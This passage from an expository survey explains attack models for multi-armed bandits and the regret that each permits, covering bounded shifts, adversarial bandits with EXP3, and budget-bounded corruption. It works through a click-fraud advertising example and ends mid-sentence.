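# Attack models for multi-armed bandits and the regret each permits: bounded-value, budget-bounded, fractional and heavy-tailed

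## The bandit problem, regret, and the ways an attack can be limited

The multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner, usually a computer program, picks one of several options with unknown rewards. It sees the reward from that option but never what the others would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of slot machines has to keep deciding which one to play next. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) recounts that Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. The learner has to choose between playing the option with the best record, which earns the most now, and trying another that may turn out to be better.

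Online advertising is a standard commercial application of bandits. For each page view, a platform picks an advert to show and earns money if the visitor clicks. It doesn't know the click probabilities, so it has to learn them while it earns. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, observe that this would be a textbook bandit problem if it weren't for click fraud. A competitor can run a bot that repeatedly makes searches that bring up a rival's advert but never clicks on it. The rival's advert then looks unpopular, so the platform stops showing it and gives the slot to the competitor's advert.

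How much harm such interference can cause depends on what the competitor can do. Researchers have defined several attack models, each a set of rules for the competitor, and the guarantees a learner can have differ greatly between them.

### The game and the score

In a stochastic bandit, a learner pulls one of K arms (options) in each of T rounds, where T is called the horizon. Each arm has a fixed probability distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. Pulling an arm gives a reward drawn from its distribution, independently of all earlier rounds. An arm's gap, Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own.

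For example, a platform might have 1,000,000 page views to fill, each with one of two adverts. Visitors click on one advert with probability 0.6 and on the other with probability 0.4. (Real click rates are far lower, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.) A click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives 0, so the gap between the adverts' mean rewards is 0.2.

Regret is the reward that the learner loses by not playing the best arm in every round. The most common form, pseudo-regret, compares expected rewards. It is the sum, over all arms, of the arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner pulls it. In the advert example, the learner loses 0.2 clicks on average each time it shows the worse advert. A learner that flips a coin in each round shows that advert 500,000 times and loses 100,000 clicks, while one that always shows it loses 200,000.

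Realised regret is the loss on one actual run: the total reward the best single arm would have given in that run, minus what the learner collected. It includes luck, which can outweigh the effect of the learner's choices. Suppose both adverts had a click probability of 0.6. Every choice would be equally good, so pseudo-regret would be zero. But over a million rounds each advert's total would have a standard deviation of about 490 clicks, and the luckier advert would on average beat any learner by about 276 clicks. For this reason Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi work with pseudo-regret. A good algorithm can hold pseudo-regret to the order of log T, whereas in general no algorithm can push expected realised regret below the order of √T.

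Pseudo-regret also averages over runs, so large losses on some runs can cancel against large gains on others. Lykouris and colleagues therefore prefer bounds that hold on nearly every run. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, bound a quantity between pseudo-regret and realised regret: the sum of the gaps of the arms the learner pulled on a single run. They also prove that a high-probability bound B on that sum carries over to realised regret, with an extra term of order √(B/Δ) up to logarithmic factors, provided the gaps are not tiny. That condition holds easily with a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds.

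### Clean and observed regret

When an attacker tampers with the rewards, the rewards the learner sees can differ from the true ones. Clean regret is the learner's loss measured in the true rewards, and observed regret is the loss measured in the rewards the learner sees. Below, "regret" means clean regret.

Whether clean or observed regret is appropriate depends on what the attack changes. Gupta and colleagues argue for clean regret in cases like click fraud and fake reviews, because the platform wants to do well with its genuine visitors, and the bot's activity matters only insofar as it misleads the algorithm. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) takes the same position on a related problem, in which the learner chooses among forecasters ("experts") and sees how all of them did. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, argues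 that observed regret is the right measure when the expert's forecast is itself corrupt, because a learner who follows the forecast suffers the resulting loss. Lykouris and colleagues also count the altered rewards.

If the attacker alters rewards before the learner draws its arm, clean and observed regret differ by at most 2C, as Ito notes. Here C is the attacker's budget, defined as the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. In each round, the learner's payoff and the best arm's payoff each move by at most that largest change, so the difference between them moves by at most twice as much. If a bound already has a term of order C, switching measures changes only the constant. If the bound grows more slowly than C, the choice of measure does matter.

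Gupta and colleagues give an example in which clean regret and observed pseudo-regret differ greatly. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. In each round the attacker tosses a fair coin and, on heads, swaps the two rewards. The learner sees two arms that each pay 1 half of the time, so no algorithm can find out which is the good one. Over a million rounds the attacker makes about 500,000 swaps, and the learner has a clean regret of about 500,000. Its observed pseudo-regret is zero, because the arms are equally good after the swaps.

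### Two algorithms and why their regret is logarithmic

With no attacker, a sensible learner does far better than one that chooses arms at random. Two algorithms show why, and many defences against attack modify one or the other.

Both start from a confidence interval around the average of the n rewards the learner has seen from an arm, since the arm's true mean is probably close to that average. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, sets the confidence radius, or margin of error, at √(2 log T / n), with natural logarithms. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded draws strays from its mean, the true mean lies within that radius with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. The chance that any interval fails during the game is then at most 2/T². Regret over the whole game is at most T, so failures add at most 2/T to the expected regret, and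 the analysis can treat every interval as always containing its true mean. In the advert example log T is about 13.8, so the radius is 0.53 after 100 pulls and shrinks to 0.1 after about 2,760.

Arm elimination works as follows:

1. Mark all arms as active.
2. Pull each active arm once.
3. Compute every active arm's interval, and drop any arm whose upper end lies below the lower end of another arm's interval.
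4. Go back to step 2 until the rounds run out.

The best arm is never eliminated, because the upper end of its interval is at least the highest mean and no other arm's lower end can exceed that mean. A worse arm remains only while its interval overlaps the best arm's, and two intervals with the same radius can overlap only if the arms' means are within four radii of each other. A worse arm that remains after n pulls therefore has Δ ≤ 4√(2 log T / n), which rearranges to n ≤ 32 log T / Δ². Each of those pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds at most 32 log T / Δ in total.

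The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, never drops anything:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. For each arm, add the confidence radius to the average reward so far.
3. Pull the arm with the highest sum, update its average and radius, and go back to step 2.

An arm can have a high sum because its rewards have been high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to pull it. Suppose UCB pulls a worse arm when every arm's average reward is within one radius of its true mean. The worse arm's sum is at least the best arm's sum, which is at least the best arm's true mean. But the worse arm's sum is also at most its own true mean plus two radii, so the gap Δ between the two means is at most two radii, and the worse arm had been pulled at most 8 log T / Δ² times. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proves that UCB's regret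 is at most 8 log T / Δ summed over the worse arms, plus (1 + π²/3) times the sum of the gaps. The bound holds after any number of rounds T and for any reward distributions on [0, 1].

Either way, regret is of order log T / Δ, summed over the worse arms. A smaller gap makes the bound larger because telling two arms apart takes a number of pulls proportional to 1/Δ², while each pull of the worse arm adds only Δ to the regret.

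For very small gaps log T / Δ overstates the loss, because an arm with gap Δ cannot cost more than ΔT even if the learner plays it all the time. Balancing the two limits gives a regret of order √(KT log T) for either algorithm, whatever the gaps. No algorithm can guarantee better than order √(KT) over all possible gaps, and with two arms and a million rounds √(KT) is about 1,400. Bounds of this kind are worst-case bounds, and bounds like log T / Δ are gap-dependent. (The order √(KT) is attainable even when the rewards are arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1 with no distribution behind them.)

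### The floor

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, studied how to sample from several populations to maximize the expected total, and proved that logarithmic regret is unavoidable. Their result covers algorithms that do reasonably well on every problem, meaning that the number of pulls of worse arms grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Some such condition is necessary because a program that always shows the first advert has zero regret whenever that advert is the better one.

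For rewards of 0 or 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)) measures how quickly coin flips with probability p reveal that the probability isn't q. As T grows, the regret of any reasonable algorithm is at least log T times the sum, over the worse arms, of Δ / kl(worse mean, best mean).

The argument behind it compares two worlds. In the real one, the second advert has click probability 0.4. In an imaginary one, its click probability is just above 0.6 and it is the best advert. After n showings of the second advert, data from the real world are roughly e^(−n·kl) times as likely in the imaginary world. If n were much smaller than log T / kl, that factor would stay well above 1/T, and the algorithm would be too likely to neglect the second advert in the imaginary world as well, where neglecting it causes regret proportional to T. A reasonable algorithm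 therefore has to show the second advert about log T / kl times.

For the two adverts, kl(0.4, 0.6) is 0.081, which gives about 170 showings of the worse advert and a regret of about 34 over a million rounds. The theorem concerns the limit of large T, so 34 is a guide rather than a strict minimum.

| Learner, two adverts, 1,000,000 rounds | Showings of the worse advert | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worse advert | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
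| Coin flip | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Arm elimination, guaranteed ceiling | 11,050 | 2,210 |
| UCB, guaranteed ceiling | 2,770 | 553 |
| log T / Δ, constants left out | 345 | 69 |
| Lai-Robbins floor | 170 | 34 |

Later work closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds, so the problem without an attacker is close to solved. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe KL-UCB, a variant that replaces the Hoeffding radius with one based on the divergence above and matches the Lai-Robbins constant for rewards of 0 or 1. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves bounds with the matching constant that hold at every horizon for normally distributed rewards.

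### What an attacker can do, and five ways to limit it

These algorithms are efficient because they act on little evidence, which also makes them easy to mislead. Suppose arm elimination is choosing between the two adverts, and an attacker turns every click on the better advert into a non-click and every non-click on the worse one into a click. After 111 showings of each, the averages are 0 and 1, the confidence radius has just fallen below 0.5, and the algorithm drops the better advert for good. Altering about 133 rewards has caused a regret of almost 200,000, twice the regret from choosing by coin flip.

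An attacker under no restriction at all, free to replace every reward by any number after seeing the learner's choice, leaves nothing to learn, because what the learner sees then need have no connection with the true means. So every attack model forbids something. Five questions separate the models:

- How large may one change be? If the reward is a click, a change moves it by at most 1. If the reward is a number with no natural ceiling, such as a reported sale, one absurd entry can wreck an average.
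- How large may the sum of the changes be? This is the budget C.
- How often may changes occur? Many models let each observation be false with some probability ε, the contamination fraction. With ε = 0.01 the attacker reaches about 10,000 of the million page views, and the number grows in step with T, which a fixed budget does not.
- Does the attacker move before or after the learner draws its arm?
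- Does the learner know the limit? If it knows C, it can widen its confidence intervals to allow for the worst that C could do. If it doesn't, its guarantee has to hold for whatever C turns out to be.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call an attacker who moves before the learner chooses an arm a medium adversary and one who moves afterwards a strong adversary. They compare how much each has to change the rewards to make the best arm look worse than its rival in every round. In the advert example, the attacker has to take a little over 0.2 off the better advert's average. A medium adversary doesn't know when the learner will show that advert, so it has to alter the reward in all million rounds, a total change of about 200,000. A strong adversary alters the reward only when the advert appears, so if the deceived learner shows it 1,000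 times, the total change is about 200. A learner can protect itself against a medium adversary by choosing at random, so that the attacker cannot predict its choice. Arm elimination takes its arms in a fixed order, so the small attack described above works even for an attacker who moves first.

The definition of C also depends on when the attacker acts. If the attacker acts before the draw, C sums the largest change to any arm in each round, pulled or not. If the attacker acts after the draw, C sums only the changes to the arms the learner pulled. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) argues that, for a learner's guarantees, changing the attacker's timing is equivalent to changing how one sums the corruption.

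In *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (2020), Guan, Ji and colleagues sorted the existing attack models into four families and added a model of their own.

| Model | Size of one change | Sum of changes | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial bandit | bounded | no limit | every round |
| Budget-bounded attack | bounded | at most C | whenever the attacker likes |
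| Fractional attack | bounded | no separate limit | a limited share of rounds, or with probability ε |
| Heavy-tailed rewards | no attacker; extreme values occur naturally | – | rarely enough for the mean to be finite |
| Guan and colleagues' own model | no limit | no limit | with probability ε in each round |

In the heavy-tailed family, the rewards naturally have outliers so extreme that their variance may be infinite, and their average converges slowly. No attacker alters them, but Guan and colleagues count the family among the attack models because, as in an attack, a few huge values can outweigh the rest. However, a heavy-tailed arm still has a finite mean, which the learner is trying to estimate, whereas an attacker who can add any number can move the average of the observed rewards anywhere.

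The grouping sorts attacks by size, sum and frequency but not by timing or the learner's knowledge, which makes some placements awkward. Guan and colleagues put the results of Jun and colleagues and of Liu and Shroff under the adversarial bandit. Both results show that a total change of order log T is enough to ruin UCB. The attackers act after seeing the learner's arm and change little in total, so these results fit better with the budget models, in a branch for strong adversaries. *CRIMED* (2023), a later paper on bandits with unbounded corruption, uses three groups instead: arbitrary bounded rewards, corruption under a total budget, and random corruption of unlimited size. It has no class for heavy tails or timing.

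## Every reward may be changed by a bounded amount

Two different models bound the attack in every round. In the adversarial bandit, an opponent picks every reward, anywhere between 0 and 1, and regret is measured on the rewards the opponent picked. In the per-round shift model, each arm has a fixed reward distribution, an attacker moves each reward by at most some amount b, and regret is measured on the true rewards. A learner can keep its regret low in the adversarial bandit whatever the opponent does, but in the shift model this depends on whether b is smaller than half the gap.

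### An opponent who picks every reward

In each round of an adversarial bandit, the opponent assigns a reward to every arm while the learner picks an arm. The rewards need not follow any pattern, so an advert may give a reward of 1 for a week and 0 after that.

Regret here is observed regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi warn that a small regret against the best fixed arm may mean little when rewards change a lot over time, because even that arm may earn very little.

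An opponent who knows a deterministic algorithm, such as UCB or arm elimination, can work out which advert the learner will show next and give it a reward of 0 and the other advert a reward of 1. After a million rounds the learner has earned nothing, while the two adverts' totals add up to 1,000,000, so one of them has at least 500,000. Regret is therefore at least T/2. If the learner tosses a coin instead, the opponent must assign the rewards without knowing the result, and the same strategy leaves the learner with about 500,000 clicks. But coin tossing alone also loses about 500,000 clicks against an opponent who always gives the first advert 1 and the other 0. The learner therefore has to choose at random while favouring the arms that have done well.

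### How EXP3 works

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed an algorithm that does both, EXP3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation). It is easiest to follow in losses, where an arm's loss is 1 minus its reward:

1. Set every arm's estimated total loss to 0.
2. Give each arm the weight exp(−η × its estimated total loss), where η is a small positive number, and draw an arm with probability proportional to its weight.
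3. Divide the loss of that arm by the probability with which the learner drew it, and add the result to the arm's estimate. Leave the other estimates alone.
4. Go back to step 2.

Dividing each observed loss by the probability of drawing that arm makes up for the rounds in which the learner doesn't see it. Suppose the learner shows an advert with probability 0.1 and the advert's loss in this round is 1. One time in ten the learner adds 10 to the estimate, and nine times in ten it adds nothing, so on average it adds 1, the true loss. The estimate is correct on average for every arm in every round, with no assumption about where the losses come from. But it is noisier for arms the learner draws less often, because it changes by larger jumps.

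The regret bound follows from tracking W, the sum of all the weights, which starts at K. In each round, p is the probability of the arm drawn and ℓ is its loss.

- In each round, log W changes by at most −η × ℓ + (η²/2) × ℓ²/p. This uses the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for positive x.
- Since ℓ is at most 1, the term ℓ²/p is at most 1/p. Its average over the learner's draw is at most K, because each arm contributes its probability times one over its probability, which is 1.
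- After T rounds, log W is therefore on average at most log K − η × (the learner's total loss) + η²KT/2.
- W is also at least the weight of the best arm alone, so log W is on average at least −η × (the best arm's total loss).

Together, the last two lines give a regret of at most log K / η + ηKT/2. A large η makes the algorithm react strongly to noise, and a small η makes it slow to drop bad arms. The bound is smallest at η = √(2 log K / (KT)), where it equals √(2KT log K). For two adverts and a million rounds, η is about 0.0008, each term is about 833, and the regret is at most 1,665 clicks, whatever the opponent does. UCB's bound of 553 in the same example is lower, but it holds only if the rewards come from fixed distributions.

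The bound of 1,665 applies to regret averaged over the learner's random draws. A single run can go much worse, because the variance of an estimate is of order 1/p. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a variant, EXP3.P, that works with rewards and adds a small bonus to every arm's estimate in every round. The bonus is larger for arms the learner rarely draws, so the estimates seldom fall far below the truth. EXP3.P also picks uniformly among all arms in a small share of the draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most 5.15 √(KT log(K/δ)), or about 16,800 clicks in the example with δ = 0.01.

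### The lower bound and the missing logarithm

Auer and colleagues also proved that no learner can guarantee a regret below √(KT)/20, about 71 clicks in the example. In their hard case, the rewards are coin flips with fixed probabilities. Every arm is a fair coin except one, which gives a reward with probability 1/2 + √(K/T), or 0.5014 for two adverts and a million rounds. At least one arm gets no more than T/K pulls. The average of T/K coin flips has a standard error of about half of √(K/T), so those pulls are too few to show whether the arm is the special one. If it is, the learner loses √(K/T) per round in at least half of the T rounds, for a total of order √(KT). In the worst case, then, an opponent who picks every reward is only slightly harder to face than coins with a tiny unknown bias.

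EXP3's bound exceeds this lower bound by a constant times √(log K), which is about 2.6 for a thousand arms. *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* (Audibert and Bubeck, 2009) removed the logarithm. Its algorithm, INF (implicitly normalized forecaster), still divides each observed reward by the probability of pulling that arm, but it replaces the exponential weights with a power function. An arm's probability is proportional to 1/(A − G)^q, where G is the arm's estimated total reward, q is a number above 1, and the algorithm solves for A in each round so that the probabilities add up to 1. A power function falls off more slowly than an exponential, so arms with lower estimated rewards keep a larger share of the pulls and their estimates are less noisy.

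With q = 1.5 the regret is at most 15 √(KT). That settled the growth rate but didn't improve the guarantee for any realistic number of arms, because 15 is smaller than √(2 log K) only when log K is above 112. (Tsallis-INF, a later relative, also adapts to random rewards.)

Audibert and Bubeck also show that this caution increases regret on easy problems. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and all others always give 0, their algorithm and their version of EXP3 still have regret of order √(KT), whereas UCB's regret is logarithmic. Their version of EXP3 pulls each arm with probability at least about √(log K / (KT)), which forces enough pulls of the bad arms to produce regret of that order.

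All of these bounds need a limited range of rewards. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives EXP3's bound for losses of up to L as L √(2KT log K), so the bound grows in proportion to the range. No guarantee is possible without a limit on the range. For example, the opponent can toss a coin to pick one of two adverts, give it a reward of M in the first round, and give no rewards afterwards. The learner misses the reward half of the time, so its expected regret is M/2, which the opponent can make as large as it likes.

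### Random rewards, each shifted by at most b

In the per-round shift model, the attacker can move the mean of each observed reward up or down by at most b. When the rewards are clicks, the attacker changes the probability that the learner sees a click. A bot can lower the better advert's apparent click probability from 0.6 to 0.55 by suppressing one click in twelve, and raise the worse advert's from 0.4 to 0.45 by turning one non-click in twelve into a click.

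It doesn't matter much whether the attacker moves before or after the learner draws its arm. The limit applies to each round separately, so the attacker cannot save unused allowance for the most important rounds.

**When 2b is less than Δ, ordinary UCB still works.** Without an attacker, UCB pulls a worse arm only while Δ ≤ 2r, except with tiny probability, where r = √(2 log T / n) is the confidence radius after n pulls. The attacker can add at most b to the worse arm's average and take at most b off the best arm's, so the condition becomes Δ − 2b ≤ 2r, which rearranges to

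n ≤ 8 log T / (Δ − 2b)².

Each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the regret from that arm is at most 8Δ log T / (Δ − 2b)², plus a small constant. The attacker has in effect shrunk the gap from Δ to Δ − 2b. UCB achieves this bound unmodified and without b as an input.

| Shift b | Gap left after the attack | Showings of the worse advert, at most about | Regret, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
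| 0 | 0.2 | 2,770 | 553 |
| 0.025 | 0.15 | 4,920 | 983 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 11,060 | 2,210 |
| 0.075 | 0.05 | 44,200 | 8,840 |
| 0.09 | 0.02 | 276,000 | 55,300 |

A shift of 0.05, a quarter of the true gap, halves the observed gap, which multiplies the bound by four. The bound rises steeply as b grows further, and from about b = 0.095 it allows the learner to show the worse advert in all million rounds.

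**When 2b is at least Δ, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.** With b = 0.1, the attacker can lower the better advert's click probability from 0.6 to 0.5 and raise the worse one's from 0.4 to 0.5, so the two look the same. The attacker can do this whichever advert is better. The learner therefore sees the same data in both cases and behaves the same way, so in one of them it shows the worse advert at least half of the time. Its regret in that case is at least ΔT/2, or 100,000 clicks. More rounds don't help, because they also look the same in both cases. With K arms, one good and the rest worse by Δ, the lower bound becomes (1 − 1/K)ΔT.

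Flipping a coin in every round also loses 100,000 clicks, so with two arms no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss beyond the threshold. UCB can do much worse. At b = 0.15, the attacker can make the better advert appear to have a click rate of 0.45 and the worse one 0.55. UCB then shows the better advert at most about 11,060 times and loses almost 198,000 clicks.

A learner usually doesn't know the gaps, so a bound that holds for all gaps is also useful. An arm with a gap above 4b keeps more than half of it after the attack, so under UCB it adds at most about four times its regret without an attack. Arms with gaps up to 4b add at most 4b per round. Regret is therefore at most of order √(KT log T) + bT. The bT term is unavoidable, since a two-armed instance with Δ = 2b forces regret bT. *Breaking the T^(3/4) Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs* (2026) proves an upper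 bound of the same form for a UCB-style algorithm when pulling one arm also gives slightly biased information about similar arms. Its bound has √(αT) in place of √(KT), where α is smaller when pulls give more information about other arms.

### Thresholds in published work

Much of the published work on small per-round errors studies misspecification, where the learner's model of the rewards is slightly wrong, rather than attacks. An error of at most b in every round affects the learner's data in the same way as an attacker with the same cap, and *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* treats it as corruption totaling bT.

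*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2020) gives a threshold for K separate arms, but for a different task, in which the learner has to name the best arm after T tests. The paper's example is a drug company with ten vaccine designs and 1,000 tests, where some test subjects turn out not to meet the trial's criteria. The attacker has a total budget C, which the learner doesn't know, and C/T is the average change per round.

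Their algorithm divides the tests into phases. In each phase it picks at random among the remaining arms, then keeps the half that did better in that phase. If C/T is below Δ/(8⌈log₂ K⌉), its probability of naming the wrong arm shrinks exponentially in T. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this in general if C/T is above 2Δ. For the two adverts, these limits are 0.025 and 0.4.

The upper limit isn't tight for two arms. Lowering the better advert from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the two adverts identical and requires an average change of only 0.2 per round. By the two-worlds argument, it is therefore already impossible to identify the better advert reliably once C/T is slightly above Δ.

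Whether the learner randomizes its pulls matters in Zhong and colleagues' model but not in the shift model. They show that if the learner pulls its arms on a fixed schedule, the attacker can succeed with an average change of only about Δ/(K log₂ K), because it changes rewards only in the rounds when the best arm is due to be pulled. The shift model caps the change in each round, so the attacker cannot make larger changes in those rounds by leaving others alone, and plain UCB withstands any shift below Δ/2.

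The threshold is lower when the learner has to generalize from one option to another. In a linear contextual bandit, the learner predicts each option's reward as a weighted sum of d features, such as the visitor's age and the time of day. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the predictions are off by less than about Δ/√d, regret is about d²/Δ up to logarithms, the same order as with a correct model. Above that level, efficient learning is impossible. With 100 features, the tolerable error is a tenth of the gap, up to constants and logarithms.

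Worst-case regret also grows with the number of features, d. According to *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021), regret in this setting must grow at least as fast as d√T + bT√d. Misspecification adds the second term, which is √d times the bT for separate arms.

Errors do less harm if they are small for the good arms. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) studies errors that are at most a fixed share s < 1 of each arm's gap. For separate arms, the UCB argument shows why this helps. The best arm has a gap of zero, so the attacker cannot change its rewards, and a worse arm's rewards can rise by at most sΔ. The remaining gap is at least (1 − s)Δ, so UCB pulls the worse arm at most 8 log T / ((1 − s)²Δ²) times, which is logarithmic in T for any s below 1.

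*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* links this case to attacks with a total budget. The errors the learner encounters total at most s times its regret, so an algorithm whose regret grows slowly enough with the total corruption keeps both the total error and the regret small.

### What EXP3's guarantee covers

EXP3 bounds observed regret for any rewards between 0 and 1, including those an attacker has altered. In the shift model, this implies little about clean regret. In the earlier example with b = 0.1, both adverts look like fair coins, so EXP3's observed regret is zero on average, but its clean regret can still be 100,000.

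At b = 0.15, the worse advert appears better by 0.1. EXP3's guarantee limits its observed regret to 1,665, so it can show the better advert at most 16,650 times, and its clean regret is at least 196,000. An algorithm with a smaller observed regret would show the better advert even less often.

EXP3 does well below the threshold. At b = 0.05, at least half of the gap remains, and EXP3 shows the worse advert at most 16,650 times, for a clean regret of at most 3,330. But this is because the shifts are capped, and UCB's upper bound on regret in the same case is lower.

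The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. Guan and colleagues class the adversarial bandit as an attack model and call EXP3 a "defense algorithm", but they measure their own algorithms by clean regret, which EXP3's theorem doesn't bound. EXP3 is a defence when observed regret is the right measure, for instance when the reward is the speed of a network route whose traffic keeps changing.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, use the regret guarantee to attack the learner. Their attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and wants it to pull one target arm. It leaves the target arm's losses unchanged and raises the loss of every other arm to 1. The learner is then playing an adversarial bandit with the altered losses, so any algorithm with low regret has to settle on the target arm.

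In the example, an attacker who wants to promote the worse advert erases every click on the better one. The observed gap is then 0.4, and EXP3 shows the better advert at most about 4,160 times. The attacker erases about 2,500 clicks, and the platform loses more than 199,000 clicks.

The attack cost is of the same order as the victim's regret bound, provided that the target arm's losses stay below 1 by a fixed margin. Ma and Zhou prove that, under this condition, an attacker who doesn't know the victim's algorithm cannot achieve a cost of lower order. The attack cost is lower against a better learner, because such a learner abandons the other arms sooner.

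Low regret, even low clean regret, doesn't always prevent this kind of hijacking. Ma and Zhou give the example of two arms whose losses differ by only 1/√T. Always pulling the worse arm gives a regret of √T, which is about what EXP3's guarantee allows, so a seller could monopolize the slot without violating the guarantee.

### Adversarial rewards with altered feedback

Some problems combine both kinds of interference. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of routing data through a network, where delays change in ways that no fixed distribution describes and an attacker who detects the packets' path can flood it with dummy traffic. In the paper's model, an opponent fixes all rewards in advance, and an attacker with a total budget C then alters the reward of the arm the learner has pulled. *Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (2018)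 had earlier studied adversarial rewards with random noise in the feedback, and proposed feedback corrupted by an adversary as a next step.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives two reasons why the altered feedback cannot be treated as part of the opponent's choices and handled by EXP3. The attacker's change depends on which arm the learner drew, whereas the opponent sets its rewards before the draw. The aim is also low clean regret, which EXP3 doesn't guarantee.

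EXP3 is vulnerable because it divides each observed reward by the probability of the pull. If the learner draws an arm with probability 0.01, erasing one click on it takes 100 off the arm's estimated total reward. An attacker who must choose before the draw gains nothing from this, because the learner draws that arm only one time in a hundred. An attacker who acts after the draw can wait for the rounds in which the learner draws the arm and erase the click then.

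Yang and colleagues prove that this attack can greatly increase the regret of any algorithm whose regret is of order √T on every two-armed problem when nobody attacks. For any κ between 0 and 1/8, an attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2 + 2κ) can push the algorithm's regret to order T^(1 − κ). With κ = 0.1, a budget of order T^0.7 causes a regret of order T^0.9. Such an algorithm rarely tries an arm that seems bad, so the attacker can keep the best arm looking bad by altering few rewards. The theorem covers only algorithms that do this well without an attack, so it leaves open whether a more cautious learner could withstand the attack without knowing the budget.

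Their own algorithm uses the budget. It is EXP3 with a bonus for arms that it has become less likely to draw. When the learner draws an arm with a probability p below the arm's previous low q, it adds C(1 − p/q) to the observed reward before dividing by p. Since (1 − p/q)/p equals 1/p − 1/q, these bonuses telescope, and by the time the probability has fallen to p they have added C/p − C to the estimate. An attacker with budget C can have lowered the estimate by at most C/p, so the bonuses offset almost all of the damage. (The algorithm limits each bonus to 1 and spreads larger ones over later draws.) Before the division, the bonuses add up to at most about C log(1/p) per arm, which bounds the regret that the protection adds.

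The resulting regret is of order √(KT log K) + KC log T. Yang and colleagues measure it as the best arm's unaltered total reward minus the learner's total after the attack, but using clean regret instead changes it by at most C. The factor K in the second term is necessary, because Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order KC for attacks made after the draw, even when the rewards are random.

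Di and Gu extend the result to linear bandits, where each arm is a vector of d numbers and its reward depends linearly on them. Their attacker also acts after the draw, and the opponent who sets the rewards may react to the learner's past choices. Their algorithm gives each arm a radius that can only grow. This radius, rather than one over the arm's probability of being drawn, limits how far one corrupted reward can move the estimates. With high probability, the algorithm's clean regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC up to logarithmic factors. The dC term matches a known lower bound, and the first term matches the best known rate without corruption. When the K arms share no features, d equals K and the bound has the same order as Yang and colleagues'.

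*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* achieved a regret rate of √(d³T) + dC and left open whether d√T + dC was possible. Di and Gu's method also achieves d√T + dC, but for a general set of actions it has to search a list of options that grows exponentially with d. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

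## A total attack budget, spent before the arm is chosen

A cap on each change forces the attacker to spread its interference over the whole game. An attacker with one budget for the whole game can instead alter a few hundred rewards completely and leave the rest alone. Lykouris and colleagues introduced this model, and most later work on corrupted bandits starts from it. Each round has four steps:

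1. The learner sets a probability for every arm.
2. Each arm's fixed distribution produces a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The attacker, who knows the probabilities, all rewards so far and the learner's past choices, replaces any of this round's rewards with other numbers between 0 and 1.
4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities and sees that arm's reward, altered or not.

As before, C sums the largest change to any arm in each round, pulled or not. For clicks, a change is either 0 or 1, so C is the number of page views in which the attacker altered something, and altering both adverts in one view adds only 1. Lykouris and colleagues require a fixed limit on C that holds on every possible run. Gupta and colleagues let C vary from run to run and state their bounds in terms of its actual value.

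An attacker that must corrupt rewards before the arm is chosen wastes much of its budget against a learner that randomizes. But UCB and arm elimination choose arms deterministically, so the attacker can predict each choice and is at no disadvantage from acting first.

### Why a small early attack is enough

The attack that made arm elimination drop the better advert needed about 133 altered rewards. If one advert always succeeds and the other always fails, the confidence intervals separate after 8 log T showings of each. The number of rewards the attacker must alter therefore grows with log T, while the number of clicks lost grows with T. If the game lasted a million times longer, the attacker would need to alter only twice as many rewards, about 265, and the platform would lose 200 billion clicks.

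The attacker can succeed by erasing clicks on the better advert alone. The averages are then 0 and about 0.4, and the intervals separate after about 690 showings of each advert, by which point the attacker has erased about 414 clicks. Arm elimination then drops the better advert and never shows it again, so no later data can correct the mistake.

### If the learner knows C

The simplest defence is a wider confidence interval. Changes that add up to at most C can move the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to the interval's radius and leave the rest of arm elimination unchanged. With high probability, the best arm's interval then contains its true mean even after the attack, and the algorithm never drops that arm.

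A worse arm stays in play only while its gap is at most four radii, as in the case without an attacker, which now means

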